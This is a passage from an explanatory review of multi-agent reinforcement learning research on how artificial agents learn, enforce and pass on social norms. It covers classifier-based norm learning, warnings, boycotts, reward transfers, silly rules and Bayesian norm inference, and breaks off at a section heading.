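In the main experiments, Vinitsky and colleagues stopped training the classifiers partway through but kept training the policies. They stopped the classifiers after 50 million steps in Clean Up and 100 million in Allelopathic Harvest, according to their list of settings. To test whether stopping the classifiers was necessary, they trained ten groups in Clean Up whose classifiers kept learning throughout. The groups' return rose sharply at first and then quickly fell.

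They offer two explanations but could not confirm either. The first is that agents may keep firing at one another, out of habit or while exploring, after free-riding disappears early in training. Only cooperators are left to hit, so the classifiers learn that the group punishes cooperation. The second is that the classifiers may forget that free-riding is punished. Once nobody free-rides, the record contains no new examples of that punishment, and a network that trains only on recent data can lose what it learned earlier. Free-riding can then return without anyone punishing it.

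Weighting punishments and non-punishments equally may make the first problem worse. If agents fire more often in some contexts than in others, the classifier will rate any context with above-average firing as punishable. Suppose all agents clean, but because they compete for apples, they fire at 2 per cent of the others they meet beside an apple and at 0.5 per cent of those they meet elsewhere. The classifier then treats standing beside an apple as a violation, and agents earn a reward for hitting cleaners that come to eat.

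CNM therefore only partly passes the test of continued learning. After the classifiers stopped learning, the agents' policies could still have drifted away from the norm, but most groups in Allelopathic Harvest changed little up to 500 million steps. One group fell back into complete free-riding. However, each agent's idea of the norm was fixed during this period, and cooperation collapsed when the classifiers kept learning.

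A classifier that has stopped learning is close to a written norm, although it comes from the group's behaviour instead of from a designer. If conditions change and another norm would serve the group better, the agents go on rewarding themselves for enforcing the old one. Someone also has to decide when the classifier should stop learning. Vinitsky and colleagues did this by watching a trial run until the classifier's accuracy, averaged over punished and unpunished cases, passed 90 per cent. Agents with different owners would have no obvious way to agree on when to stop.

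The experiments also kept the same agents in each group throughout. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) conjectures that newcomers will adopt a population's existing norms, because each sanction steers them toward what the group approves. A newcomer with CNM would need a classifier that was still learning, and it would see few violations to learn from in a well-behaved group.

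Some evidence suggests that ordinary learners struggle to join a group even when violations occur. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed newcomers in communities with a hidden, arbitrary norm, where every punishment was visible. Two small neural networks, trained from scratch for a million steps on each norm, finished their task without a violation in only 8.0 and 12.7 per cent of test episodes. These agents had no separate classifier, so CNM might still help.

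### Warnings and cold looks

Punishing an agent with a beam takes away time in which it could have worked. People often respond to a violation with a remark or a frown instead. *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024) tested whether such signals help in a simulated pandemic with 100 agents, 30 of them infected at the start. Agents move between home, a park, a café and a clinic, where they can get a vaccine. The norm that infected agents must stay out of public places was written into the simulation, so agents had to learn to follow it but didn't have to discover it.

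Healthy agents can respond to a violation in several ways. A sanction forces the infected agent to quarantine at home. A "tell" explicitly warns it that quarantine may follow. A "hint" is a sign of disapproval, such as coldness, from which the infected agent has to infer that quarantine may follow. Agents that witness a signal can learn from it too. The learning algorithm treats tells and hints as possible sanctions, giving a tell 50 per cent of the weight of a real sanction and a hint 30 per cent.

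Tzeng and colleagues compared five societies, averaging each over 20 runs. Agents in one society sent no signals. In another, the chance of a forced quarantine was 38 per cent. In the other three, the chance of quarantine was 20 per cent and the chance of a milder signal was 18 per cent, which kept the number of signals equal. In the society with "emotions", agents immediately found expressions of disapproval unpleasant but didn't treat them as a forecast. In the society with hints, agents found the hints unpleasant and also treated them as a forecast.

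| Signals | Infected agents staying home | Healthy | Dead | Vaccinated | Goal satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 46% | 41% | 82% | 0.19 |
| Quarantine only | 96% | 78% | 20% | 37% | 0.26 |
| Quarantine and warnings | 95% | 76% | 21% | 35% | 0.26 |
| Quarantine and emotions | 95% | 67% | 29% | 33% | 0.23 |
| Quarantine and hints | 99% | 98% | 2% | 94% | 0.31 |

The society with hints did best on every measure, and its agents almost never had to force anyone into quarantine. But compliance differed little, with at least 95 per cent of infected agents staying home in all four societies with signals. Vaccination, which no norm required, differed much more. Tzeng and colleagues say that agents in the society with hints learned that vaccination maximised their payoff, but this doesn't explain why so few agents learned it in the other three societies with signals. The health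 figures are therefore weak evidence about how well hints enforce a norm.

The comparison also favours hints because each one affected an agent twice, as an unpleasant experience and as a forecast, while a warning was only a forecast. Equal numbers of hints and warnings were therefore not equally strong. The better-supported conclusion is that a society can replace about half of its forced quarantines with milder signals and lose almost no compliance.

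All 100 agents also shared one policy's parameters, so what one agent learned changed how all of them behaved. That is a reasonable shortcut for a simulation, but agents with different owners would each have to learn from the signals alone.

### What the agents have to see

A signal of disapproval, such as a cold look, works only if the other agent understands it. Tzeng and colleagues assume that agents can interpret every signal and that every signal is honest. CNM similarly relies on a record in which every agent sees every punishment and knows that it is one. Real punishments are often ambiguous. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that a driver may honk to warn of danger rather than to criticise.

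They tested part of this assumption in Clean Up by training each classifier only on the punishments its own agent had observed. Over ten runs, these groups still did better than ordinary learners, but not as well as groups with the public record. Each agent sees fewer examples, and not the same ones as other agents, so what they learn about the norm is likely to be noisier. CNM can therefore still help when agents see only some of the punishments, at least in a small world where they often meet.

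The agents' colours also help the classifier, and a real environment might not provide them. A classifier given a single image can learn only norms whose violations leave a visible trace. Without colours, it could not distinguish an agent that had just cleaned from one that had idled all day, or learn a rule about the order of events, such as cleaning before the next bell. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest giving it short video clips instead.

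Visible traces can also make a cooperative agent look like a free rider. In an early version of Allelopathic Harvest, agents that had done their share of planting turned grey when they ate, so they learned to keep recolouring berries just to avoid being mistaken for free riders. Vinitsky and colleagues then changed the environment so that agents turn grey less often as the field approaches a single colour. In Clean Up, an agent can eat 20 apples before the next one turns it grey.

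### The built-in wish to punish

CNM also assumes that every agent wants to punish what its group punishes. Vinitsky and colleagues justify this with research suggesting that people have such a motive. In a third ablation, they lowered α from 1 to 0.9 and β from 2 to 0.9 in Clean Up. The groups' return fell slightly but stayed above that of ordinary learners. Since α hardly changed, the ablation mainly tests a lower β, the penalty for punishing out of line with the group. With β at 0.9, an agent that hits a rival against the norm to win an apple gains 0.1 overall, whereas at 2 it would have lost 1. Norms therefore survived even when agents could profit a little from misusing the beam.

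A strong motive to punish can also lead agents to punish everything. If they all did, each classifier would predict punishment everywhere, and every punishment would earn α. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) report this outcome in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*. They tested CNM in the Coin Game, where two agents collect coins on a small grid and each loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of its colour. Both agents ended up punishing every action, and neither learned to collect coins. CNM also failed to produce cooperation in the paper's three other games.

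This result is a reason for caution, but it doesn't refute the original work. Tang and colleagues cite Yaman and colleagues as their source for CNM, so their version may differ from the original. In the Coin Game, the group whose standard each agent learns has only two members. The original experiments had more agents, and a punisher had to get a target within range and use a step to fire, which limited how much it could earn from punishment alone.

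Tang and colleagues instead propose a method in which each agent learns which of the others' actions most reduce its own reward. A fixed rule then makes it punish those actions in proportion to the harm, and less often if earlier punishments had no effect. With this method, agents cooperated in all four games. In the Coin Game, the pair earned 24.6 points in total, compared with 0.01 when a randomly initialized network judged which actions were harmful. The method needs neither a public record nor a motivation to agree with others, but it is closer to retaliation than to a shared norm because each agent judges by its own losses. As in CNM, the network that identifies violations stops learning before the end of training.

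Both methods build in the willingness to punish, as do Yaman and colleagues, whose agents have no choice about it. In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) object that a model which forces agents to punish by a fixed scheme can't show whether they would punish cooperators unfairly or leave the burden of punishing violators to others, which is called second-order free-riding. CNM agents can choose not to punish, so the objection applies to them less directly, but their internal reward encourages punishment they might otherwise avoid.

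An owner could gain by removing Ω, just as they could by removing a built-in violation cost. The agent would no longer use steps on firing, but it would still share in the harvest that the other agents' enforcement protects.

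## Why would an agent pay to punish, and do pointless rules help?

Second-order free-riders obey a norm but leave the burden of punishing violators to others. Dasgupta and Musolesi note that punishers also risk retaliation, which gives an agent another reason not to punish.

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses a ten-agent game to show how enforcement breaks down. A contributor pays 1 to add 3 to a common pot, which the agents share equally. A defector pays nothing and still takes its share. A punisher contributes and also pays 0.35 to punish each defector. Each defector loses 2 for every punisher in the group.

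| Punishers | Contributors | Defectors | Each punisher gets | Each contributor gets | Each defector gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | – |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 0.70 | 1.40 | −3.60 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | −0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | – | 0.50 | 1.50 |

A punisher earns 0.35 less than a contributor for each defector in the group. Without defectors the two earn the same, so punishers have no reason to remain punishers, and once they are gone, defecting earns the most. Yet a single punisher would be enough to deter defection, because a defector would lose 2 to that punisher and save only 0.7, since 0.3 of its own contribution would have come back to it.

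In the full game, agents can also opt out for a fixed reward of 1. Dong and colleagues calculated how learning agents would change their behaviour from every starting mixture and found that cooperation always died out.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed a metanorm, which *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) describes as punishing those who fail to punish. When Dong and colleagues made their punishers also fine agents who contribute but don't punish, cooperation became stable in groups that started with enough punishers. But their game had no agent that punishes defectors and spares these contributors. Such an agent would save money whenever there were contributors to fine, so punishers would again have a reason to leave some of the punishing to others.

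Second-order free-riders can also be hard to identify. Perc (2012), in *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders*, points out that when everybody contributes, nobody can tell who would have punished a defector. If the group instead collects money for punishment in advance, it can see who hasn't paid.

### What researchers have tried

In Tang and colleagues' experiments, ordinary learners often failed to cooperate even when they could fine one another. Researchers have therefore rewarded agents for punishing, given them a built-in motivation to punish (as in CNM), had compliant agents boycott violators, or let agents pass rewards to one another.

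Tang and colleagues call it "clearly unrealistic" to assume that agents receive a direct reward for punishing others. Such rewards can also distract agents from their task. In three of the four games, a method that rewarded agents for penalising others did worse than ordinary learning without such rewards.

In Tang and colleagues' own method, the punisher pays for each fine. They analyse a public goods game like the one in the shield experiments, where each of five agents can contribute 1, and the total is multiplied by 3 and shared equally. An agent gets back 0.6 from its own contribution, so contributing costs it 0.4, and fines from the other four deter it from keeping its money if each fine is above 0.1. The cost of punishing doesn't affect this threshold because an agent pays it whether or not it contributes.

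In simulations, the cost of punishing mattered when fines were small. With a fine of 0.2, the agents cooperated fully only if punishing cost no more than 0.4, while with fines of 0.3 or more they cooperated at every cost tested, up to 1.4. The method shows that costly punishment can work if agents carry it out, but these agents punished because a fixed rule required it.

Dong and colleagues instead pushed agents that behave alike to punish alike. In the ten-agent game, contributors and punishers both contribute, so the less common type switches to the majority's behaviour with a probability of 0.2. This made cooperation stable from some starting points. But if most contributors don't punish, the same pressure leads the remaining punishers to stop, so getting punishment started is still a problem.

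They also tested the idea in Cleanup. Each agent could reward or penalise any other agent by giving up a tenth of what the other received or lost. In a group of five, some agents began to reward cleaners after about 2 million steps, while others ate the apples without rewarding anyone. The harvest rose and fell until the pressure to act alike took effect. By 3.9 million steps, three agents were picking apples and rewarding the two that cleaned. Without that pressure, performance dropped sharply, especially in larger groups.

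The reward scheme helped because a cleaner received ten times what the giver gave up, and the training program supplied the rest. An owner could remove the pressure to act alike, just as they could remove a penalty for violations.

### Boycotting violators

A group without police can still make violations unprofitable by competing harder with the violators. Sun, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *A Regulation Enforcement Solution for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, combined a detector that identifies violators with a change to the compliant agents' rewards:

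R′_i = R_i − B·(average reward of the detected violators)

A compliant agent now gains by picking apples that a violator would otherwise pick, and B sets how much this gain counts. In the first experiment, five agents gathered apples under a rule against taking more than three at a time. Four complied, and the fifth took up to five. The table gives the apples collected per episode, with group totals calculated from the averages.

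| Boycott strength B | Each compliant agent | Violator | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No violator | 984.7 | – | 4,924 |
| 0 | 976.0 | 1,063.3 | 4,967 |
| 0.5 | 963.8 | 1,013.9 | 4,869 |
| 1 | 949.5 | 891.7 | 4,690 |
| 2 | 909.9 | 818.0 | 4,458 |

At B = 1 the violator earned less than the 984.7 it would have earned by complying, so the boycott worked as a deterrent. Boycotting left each compliant agent with about 27 fewer apples per episode. The rule did little good in this environment, because the group collected slightly more with an unpunished violator than with none. The experiment therefore provides evidence about deterrence, but little about whether the norm was worth enforcing.

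A second experiment made the violator stronger than the others, and B then had to be 1.5 before violating stopped paying.

Sun and colleagues also trained groups of ten agents in which eight always complied and two could comply or violate. These are the numbers of apples that one of those two collected, with B set to 2 for the boycott.

| | Other complies, no boycott | Other violates, no boycott | Other complies, boycott | Other violates, boycott |
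|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 728.1 | 677.4 | 728.1 | 683.1 |
| Violate | 935.0 | 844.2 | 481.0 | 677.8 |

Without a boycott, an agent did better by violating, whether or not the other agent did. A boycott made complying the better choice, but by less than 1 per cent if the other agent was violating. One likely reason is that the formula averages over violators, so two violators each attract only half as much hostility as a lone one. A larger group of violators might well escape punishment.

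The boycott also leaves second-order free-riding unsolved. A compliant agent could ignore violators, pick apples and leave the burden of the boycott to others. No agent in these experiments could do that, because Sun and colleagues kept at least 80 per cent of each group compliant and wrote the boycott into those agents' rewards. They do recognise that a strong boycott could discourage agents from complying.

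### Letting agents pass rewards to one another

If the victim of a violation receives compensation, it gains by enforcing the norm. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a method called DRIVE. An agent that has just done at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts the reported reward from its own recent average and sends back the difference. The first agent adds the lowest difference it receives to the reward it learns from. Each neighbour takes the lowest difference it has calculated and subtracts it from its own learning reward.

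Suppose an agent repeatedly defects against a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. The defector reports 4, and the cooperator replies with −4 because it has averaged 0. The defector then learns from a reward of 4 − 4 = 0 and the cooperator from 0 + 4 = 4, so they have swapped payoffs.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 4 (before the exchange, 0) |
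| Defect | 0 (before the exchange, 4) | 1 |

Cooperating is now better whatever the partner does. The size of the transfer also adjusts when rewards change. An older method, MATE, has agents exchange tokens of a fixed value. In this game a token worth 1 is just enough, but if every payoff were five times as large, defecting against a defector would again be better.

Altmann and colleagues compared the methods in an iterated prisoner's dilemma, the Coin Game with two and four agents, and a harvesting game with twelve, running each method 20 times. With constant rewards, DRIVE and MATE did about equally well in the larger games. The researchers then changed the rewards during training, increasing them fivefold in one schedule and shrinking them to about 2 per cent of their original size in another. DRIVE kept the agents cooperating, apart from brief dips in a schedule where rewards sometimes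 fell almost to zero. MATE lost cooperation in nearly every case and sometimes did worse than learning without incentives.

These tests scale every agent's reward by the same factor. If different owners measured reward in different units, the difference between two agents' rewards would mean little.

DRIVE also can't punish a violator without the violator's help. A defector that reports nothing keeps its payoff of 4, at least until its partner stops cooperating. Altmann and colleagues argue that withholding reports brings no lasting advantage, but it could still destroy the cooperation the method is meant to protect. They also acknowledge that false replies can penalise agents that did nothing wrong.

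### Harmless rules as a source of information

However a group motivates its members to punish, they also need to know whether enough others still enforce the rules. Waiting for someone to break an important rule is a risky way to find out. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, argue that silly rules offer a safer way. A silly rule is a norm against something harmless, so nobody else directly gains when an agent obeys it.

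One example comes from the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. All but one of the men use only dark feathers on their arrows, although bright ones would presumably fly as well. Others mock the man who uses bright feathers, and he doesn't socialise with the rest of the village. Anyone who watches this learns that the group still punishes people who break its rules.

In the model, agents meet in pairs. One is the potential victim of an outsider, and the other is a bystander. The outsider obeys the rule only if the bystander is a punisher. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 if the outsider obeys and loses 1 if not. Under a silly rule, the victim gains and loses nothing either way. Punishers lose a small amount in every meeting by signalling that they will punish. Any agent can leave the group for good and get 0 from then on, so staying is worthwhile only if more than half the members are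 punishers and the loss from signalling is small enough.

The agents don't know what share of the group punishes, so they estimate it from what they have seen. An agent that starts with counts of 1.2 punishers and 0.8 non-punishers puts the share at 60 per cent. If its first bystander doesn't punish, the estimate drops to 1.2/3, or 40 per cent, and the agent expects to lose by staying. So one unlucky meeting can make it leave a group that has enough punishers to be worth staying in. But if nine in ten meetings concern silly rules, the agent sees about ten bystanders for each meeting that puts its own reward at risk. The silly-rule meetings are added to the important ones, which happen as often as before.

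Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, if signalling does not reduce agents' rewards, the loss from uncertainty about the share of punishers shrinks to zero as the proportion of meetings that concern silly rules approaches 100 per cent. In the proof, an agent watches 1/√(1 − d) meetings before deciding whether to leave, where d is that proportion. At d = 0.99, it watches ten meetings, and an average of only 0.1 of them concern an important rule.

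They also simulated groups of 100 agents, with these results.

| Actual share of punishers | Members' confidence in their estimate | Effect of many silly rules |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | High | Groups shrink and collapse more often |
| 60% | Low | More groups survive, if signalling is cheap |
| 40% | Low | Groups collapse sooner, if signalling is cheap |

In the second case, about 75 per cent of groups in which nine in ten meetings were silly survived 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. The quick collapse in the third case is a benefit because members of a group with too few punishers are better off leaving.

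The first case shows the harm silly rules do when agents can learn nothing from them. When 60 per cent of agents are punishers, an agent gains an average of 0.1 from a meeting about an important rule, since it is the victim half the time. If a punisher loses 0.02 per meeting by signalling and nine in ten meetings are about silly rules, it loses 0.2 over ten meetings and gains only 0.1, so it leaves.

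Second-order free-riding can't arise in this model because each agent is permanently a punisher or a non-punisher. A punisher can quit the group, but it can't stay and stop punishing. The model explains how silly rules reveal whether rules are being enforced, but it assumes a supply of enforcers rather than explaining it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ask whether many artificial agents that ignore silly rules, such as self-driving cars, would make it harder for people to judge whether others still enforce the important ones. Researchers have since also used arbitrary norms to test language models, because the models can't have memorised them, for example in *Reading the Room* (2026).

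### The poisonous berry

Agents that start out knowing nothing also have to learn how to punish. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, tested whether a silly rule helps. They trained populations of 12 learners and drew 8 of them for each episode of 1,000 steps. The agents gathered berries of 24 colours, and each berry was worth 4 points. One colour was poisonous, but the poison took effect only after 100 steps, when it reduced the value of every berry the agent ate to 1 point. By then the agent had eaten many other berries, so it was unlikely to learn which one had caused the drop.

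A taboo can bring the bad consequence closer to the act. When an agent ate a forbidden berry, it changed colour in the eyes of the others but not in its own. Any agent could fire a beam at another, with these effects:

| Target | Punisher | Target's loss | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked agent | −20 | 35 | −55 |
| Marked agent | −20 + 35 = +15 | 35 | −20 |

A hit removed the mark. The environment decided which berries were taboo, and each population trained under one of three sets of rules.

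| Condition | Taboo berries | Time spent poisoned | Hits on unmarked agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | None | Did not fall | Disappeared fastest |
| Important rule | The poisonous one | Fell | Fell, but rose again in some populations |
| Silly rule | The poisonous one and a harmless one | Fell further | Fell and stayed low |

The agents never learned to avoid the poison without a taboo. With a taboo, they first stopped hitting unmarked agents, then became good at hitting marked ones, and only then began to avoid the taboo berries. Early in training, agents that also had the silly rule ate more taboo berries and were punished more, as one would expect with twice as many forbidden colours. Later they ate fewer taboo berries in total than agents with only the important rule.

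The effect on reward was more limited. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and compared the groups' total rewards, including the reward lost to punishment. Groups with the silly rule had significantly higher rewards in three periods in the middle of training, and two of these differences remained significant after correcting for the ten comparisons. The advantage had gone by the end of training, so the silly rule helped the agents learn sooner but didn't make them permanently better off.

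### Practice in punishing

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), the journal version of the study, attributes the result to a difference between learning to punish and learning to comply. Agents punish the same way for every taboo, by noticing a marked agent, chasing it and hitting it, but they have to learn compliance separately for each berry. A second taboo gives them more violators to practise on. Once they punish quickly and reliably, other agents can more easily connect the punishment to the berry they have just eaten. Unlike the earlier argument about information, this explanation doesn't involve agents deciding whether to stay in the group.

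Some evidence supports this explanation. Among the 15 populations with only the important rule, those that punished more in the first fifth of training tended to spend less time poisoned in the second fifth (a correlation of −0.79). In populations that also had the silly rule, the correlation was weaker (−0.39) and could have been due to chance. The researchers also placed single agents in an empty room with either a berry or a marked agent. Those trained with the silly rule were quicker to hit the marked agent and more reluctant to eat the poison.

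The benefit also depended on the environment. Köster and colleagues expected it to grow with the number of agents, because agents in a crowded world see more violations and travel less far to punish them. They also expected it to be larger when the poison was harder to identify. Enforcing a silly rule uses up reward, so it is worthwhile only when the agents would otherwise take a long time to learn something valuable.

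They varied the number of agents from 6 to 10, the number of berry colours from 16 to 28 and the delay of the poison from 50 to 150 steps. All three significantly affected the benefit of silly rules, mostly in the expected direction. But the pattern was uneven, and the benefit was largest with 8 agents rather than 10. A designer couldn't predict from these results how many silly rules another group needs, or whether it needs any.

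### Who pays the punisher?

A correct hit earned the punisher 15 points, almost as much as four berries, although the group as a whole lost 20. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they gave the agents a "hefty reward" for punishing and did not show that punishment would evolve. In the populations without rules, firing never earned a reward and the agents gave it up fastest, which suggests what would happen if the reward disappeared.

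The berries don't pose a social dilemma either, because they are plentiful and a poisonous one harms only the agent that eats it. An agent that obeys the taboo is better off for it, which often isn't true of an agent that cleans the river. The experiment is good evidence that a silly rule can help agents learn enforcement faster, but it doesn't show that the rule would help a group whose members are tempted to free-ride.

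A harder test would remove the reward for punishing once the agents punish accurately, and let them keep learning. If they stopped punishing, the silly rule would have helped them learn a skill they had no reason to use without the reward. Köster and colleagues suggest that agents would also learn to punish those who fail to punish, if the environment marked them as violators. But in their setup, the environment would then reward that punishment too.

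## Can an agent infer norms by watching others?

A newcomer to a well-behaved group sees few punishments, but it can still learn norms from how the others behave. An agent that walks past a ripe apple, or leaves the orchard to clean the river, gives up reward that a purely selfish agent would have taken. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) describes agents that treat such behaviour as evidence of a norm, in experiments that involve no punishment.

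### Norms as hypotheses

Their model, the norm-augmented Markov game, starts from an ordinary Markov game and gives each agent a list of candidate norms. A candidate ν is a function that takes an agent's history and returns 1 if the agent has broken the norm and 0 if it hasn't. Each agent assumes that everyone follows some shared set of these norms nearly all the time and otherwise pursues their own reward. It doesn't know which set. Its own reward becomes

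R′_i = R_i − Σ P_i(ν)·C_i(ν)·ν(h)

where the sum runs over the candidates, P_i(ν) is the probability that agent i gives to norm ν, C_i(ν) is its violation cost and h is its history. Suppose an agent is 40 per cent sure that a norm protects a certain apple. If the apple is worth 1 and the violation cost is 1, taking it is worth 0.6.

A normative equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which all agents hold the same beliefs about the norms and expect to comply with them nearly all the time. The shared beliefs coordinate the agents as the traffic lights coordinated the drivers. If these beliefs settle on one set of norms, that set is stable. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan point out that high enough violation costs guarantee this.

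### How an observation changes a belief

The agents update their beliefs with Bayes' rule, which is simplest to state in odds:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the act if the norm holds) / (probability of the act if it doesn't)

An observer starts by giving each candidate norm a probability of 0.05, or odds of 1 to 19. Suppose it watches an agent choose between two equally good cells, one of which a candidate norm forbids. The agent would avoid that cell half the time without the norm, and always if it followed the norm strictly, so each avoidance doubles the odds that the norm holds. After eight avoidances the odds are 256 to 19, a probability of 0.93. The ninth raises the probability to 0.96, past the 0.95 threshold at which the observer starts to comply.

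The observers in the model expect others to be less strict than this. They assume that an agent chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(Q(a)), where Q(a) is the action's long-run value to that agent, including any violation cost. How much an observer learns from seeing an agent avoid an action therefore depends on what the agent gave up. The next table uses the violation cost of 1 from the experiments and ignores later consequences.

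| Value of the forbidden cell | Chance of avoiding it without the norm | Chance with the norm | Avoidances needed to reach 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 less than the other cell | 0.73 | 0.88 | 32 |
| The same | 0.50 | 0.73 | 16 |
| 1 more, because it holds an apple | 0.27 | 0.50 | 10 |

Violations count as evidence against the norm. When the two cells are equally good, seeing an agent step onto the forbidden one multiplies an observer's odds that the norm exists by 0.54, which cancels the evidence from fewer than two avoidances. An occasional violation therefore doesn't persuade observers that the norm no longer holds.

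The experiments used 68 candidate norms. An exact calculation would have to compare every possible combination of them, about 3 × 10²⁰, so the agents use a shortcut called a mean-field approximation, updating each candidate separately as if it were the only norm.

### Planning around prohibitions and obligations

The candidate norms are prohibitions and obligations with deadlines, like those in the merchant's world. One prohibition forbids moving onto a cell that holds an apple and lies in another agent's territory. One obligation requires a cleaner to clean the river within 20 steps of finding it more than 30 per cent dirty.

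Prohibitions are easy to plan around because each concerns a single move, and the agent can subtract the penalty for a violation from that move's value. Obligations take many steps to fulfil, so the agents switch between two ways of planning. Most of the time, an agent plans to collect apples, avoids prohibited moves and ignores obligations. When something triggers an obligation, the agent stops pursuing apples and plans a route to the obligation's goal, and reaching it earns a reward of 1. It still avoids prohibited moves on the way and queues any further obligations. This keeps planning manageable, but the agent can't prepare for an obligation before it arises, for instance by cleaning while it happens to be at the river.

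In principle, an agent should weight each possible violation by its belief in the norm, as in the formula for R′. The experiments use two simpler rules. With thresholding, an agent obeys every norm to which it assigns a probability of at least 0.95. With sampling, it draws a set of norms at random according to its beliefs, obeys them for 10 or 15 steps and then draws again. It therefore obeys a norm with a probability of 0.05 in one draw out of 20 on average.

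### Three hundred steps of watching

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested the agents in a Melting Pot world that combines the river of Clean Up, the orchards of Commons Harvest and marked territories. An apple adds 1 to an agent's reward, and every action subtracts 0.01. Each agent looks like a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian", and some norms apply to only one of these roles. The 68 candidate norms include many near-copies, such as duties to clean the river when it is 30, 35 or 40 per cent dirty, and some absurd rules, such as a ban on moving while facing east. They ran each condition 13 times.

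In the first experiment, one learner watched three experienced agents for 300 steps. These agents followed up to five norms, including the cleaner's duty, a ban on taking apples from others' territory and a farmer's duty to pay its cleaner in apples. Recall is the share of the real norms that the learner inferred, and precision is the share of its inferred norms that were real. The last column is a rough estimate calculated from these averages.

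| Norms in force | Recall | Precision | False norms believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 12 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 12 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.32 | 9 |

The learner found most of the real norms, but it also inferred about ten false ones, regardless of how many real norms were in force. Precision rises down the table mainly because there were more real norms to find. With five norms in force, watching for 300 steps instead of 75 raised recall from 0.25 to 0.83 but lowered precision from 0.47 to 0.32.

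The farmer's duty to pay its cleaner in apples was the hardest to learn, and the average belief that this duty existed was only 0.4 at the end. A farmer had to chase its cleaner around the map to hand over the apples and often failed. The learner treated these failures as evidence that the duty didn't exist.

### Why the learner believes in norms that don't exist

One cause is the shortcut of judging each candidate norm separately. Suppose two candidates each make an observed act twice as likely, and the learner sees nine such acts. Judged separately, each candidate reaches a probability of 0.96. But either norm could explain the acts without the other, and an exact calculation would take this into account. If the two together predict the acts no better than one does, each ends up with a probability of about 0.50. The learner would be 98 per cent sure that at least one of the norms holds,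 but it would keep watching before deciding which.

Some of the false norms that arise this way are harmless. An agent that cleans whenever the river is more than 30 per cent dirty also satisfies a duty to clean at 40 per cent. Precision still counts these harmless norms as errors, so it makes the learner look worse than judging it by its behaviour would.

Other false norms come from situations that never arise. The experienced agents kept the river fairly clean, so the learner never saw anyone move while it was more than 55 per cent dirty, and it concluded that moving was forbidden then. If the river got that dirty, an agent that believed in the ban would have a reason to stand still when somebody needed to go and clean.

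Li, Petruchik and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare*, tried to remove useless norms by letting agents test them. They used the same kind of Bayesian update in a simulation based on records from a vertigo clinic. Two real protocols required doctors to use three standard tests and to attend regular teaching sessions, and each experiment added six invented norms. Every 100 steps, the agents practised the norms they believed in and adjusted their beliefs based on the results. After 5,000 steps, the average belief across 20 agents was 0.87 for one real protocol and 0.80 for the other, higher than for any invented norm.

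This improvement depends on feedback from the simulation, which rewarded agents for following the real protocols and penalized them for violations. In a community whose norms are arbitrary, an agent might not be able to tell whether it is following a real norm or an imagined one unless other members react.

### What the norms did for the group

The second experiment compared groups whose experienced members followed all five norms with groups whose members followed none. Total reward kept rising in the groups with norms, while agents in the groups without them soon stripped the orchards. The share of fields where apples hardly regrew also rose rapidly in the groups without norms. The cleaning duties helped most. The ban on picking apples where few were left made little difference, perhaps because agents that obeyed it gave up about as many apples as they saved.

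These results show that the norms were useful, but they are weaker evidence for the value of learning them. Three of the four agents knew the norms from the start, and the experiment had no group in which the fourth agent failed to learn them.

### Passing norms on to newcomers

The third experiment directly tests whether norms survive when members are replaced. Six agents lived in the world, two in each role, and three of them knew the norms at the start. Each agent died after a fixed number of steps, and a newcomer with the same role and a belief of 0.05 in every candidate norm took its place. The deaths were staggered, so newcomers always had older agents to watch.

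The ban on taking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, with a newcomer arriving about every eight steps, but the group forgot all the obligations. Even lifespans of 600 steps didn't reliably prevent this. That surprised Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, since a single learner had picked up most obligations in 300 steps.

They suggest two reasons. First, everyone demonstrates a general prohibition, but only agents in the right role demonstrate an obligation, so a young cleaner had just one other cleaner to watch. Second, the agents chose which norms to follow by sampling from their beliefs, with a new draw every 10 steps. If an agent was on its way to the river and the next draw left out the duty to clean, it went back to picking apples. Suppose a job takes three draws to finish and the duty must appear in all three. An agent with a belief of 0.8 in the duty finishes the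 job about half the time, while an agent with a belief of 0.5 finishes it one time in eight. Each abandoned job gives the others less reason to believe in the duty, so they abandon more jobs too.

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) restates the conjecture that newcomers adopt a population's existing norms. The experiment supports this, even without sanctions, for a prohibition that everyone visibly follows all the time. But it suggests that newcomers may have more trouble learning to clean the river, because cleaning is an obligation. An agent can follow a ban on overharvesting by doing nothing, but newcomers can only learn a duty to clean if they see others cleaning often enough to notice it.

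### Norms that start from nothing

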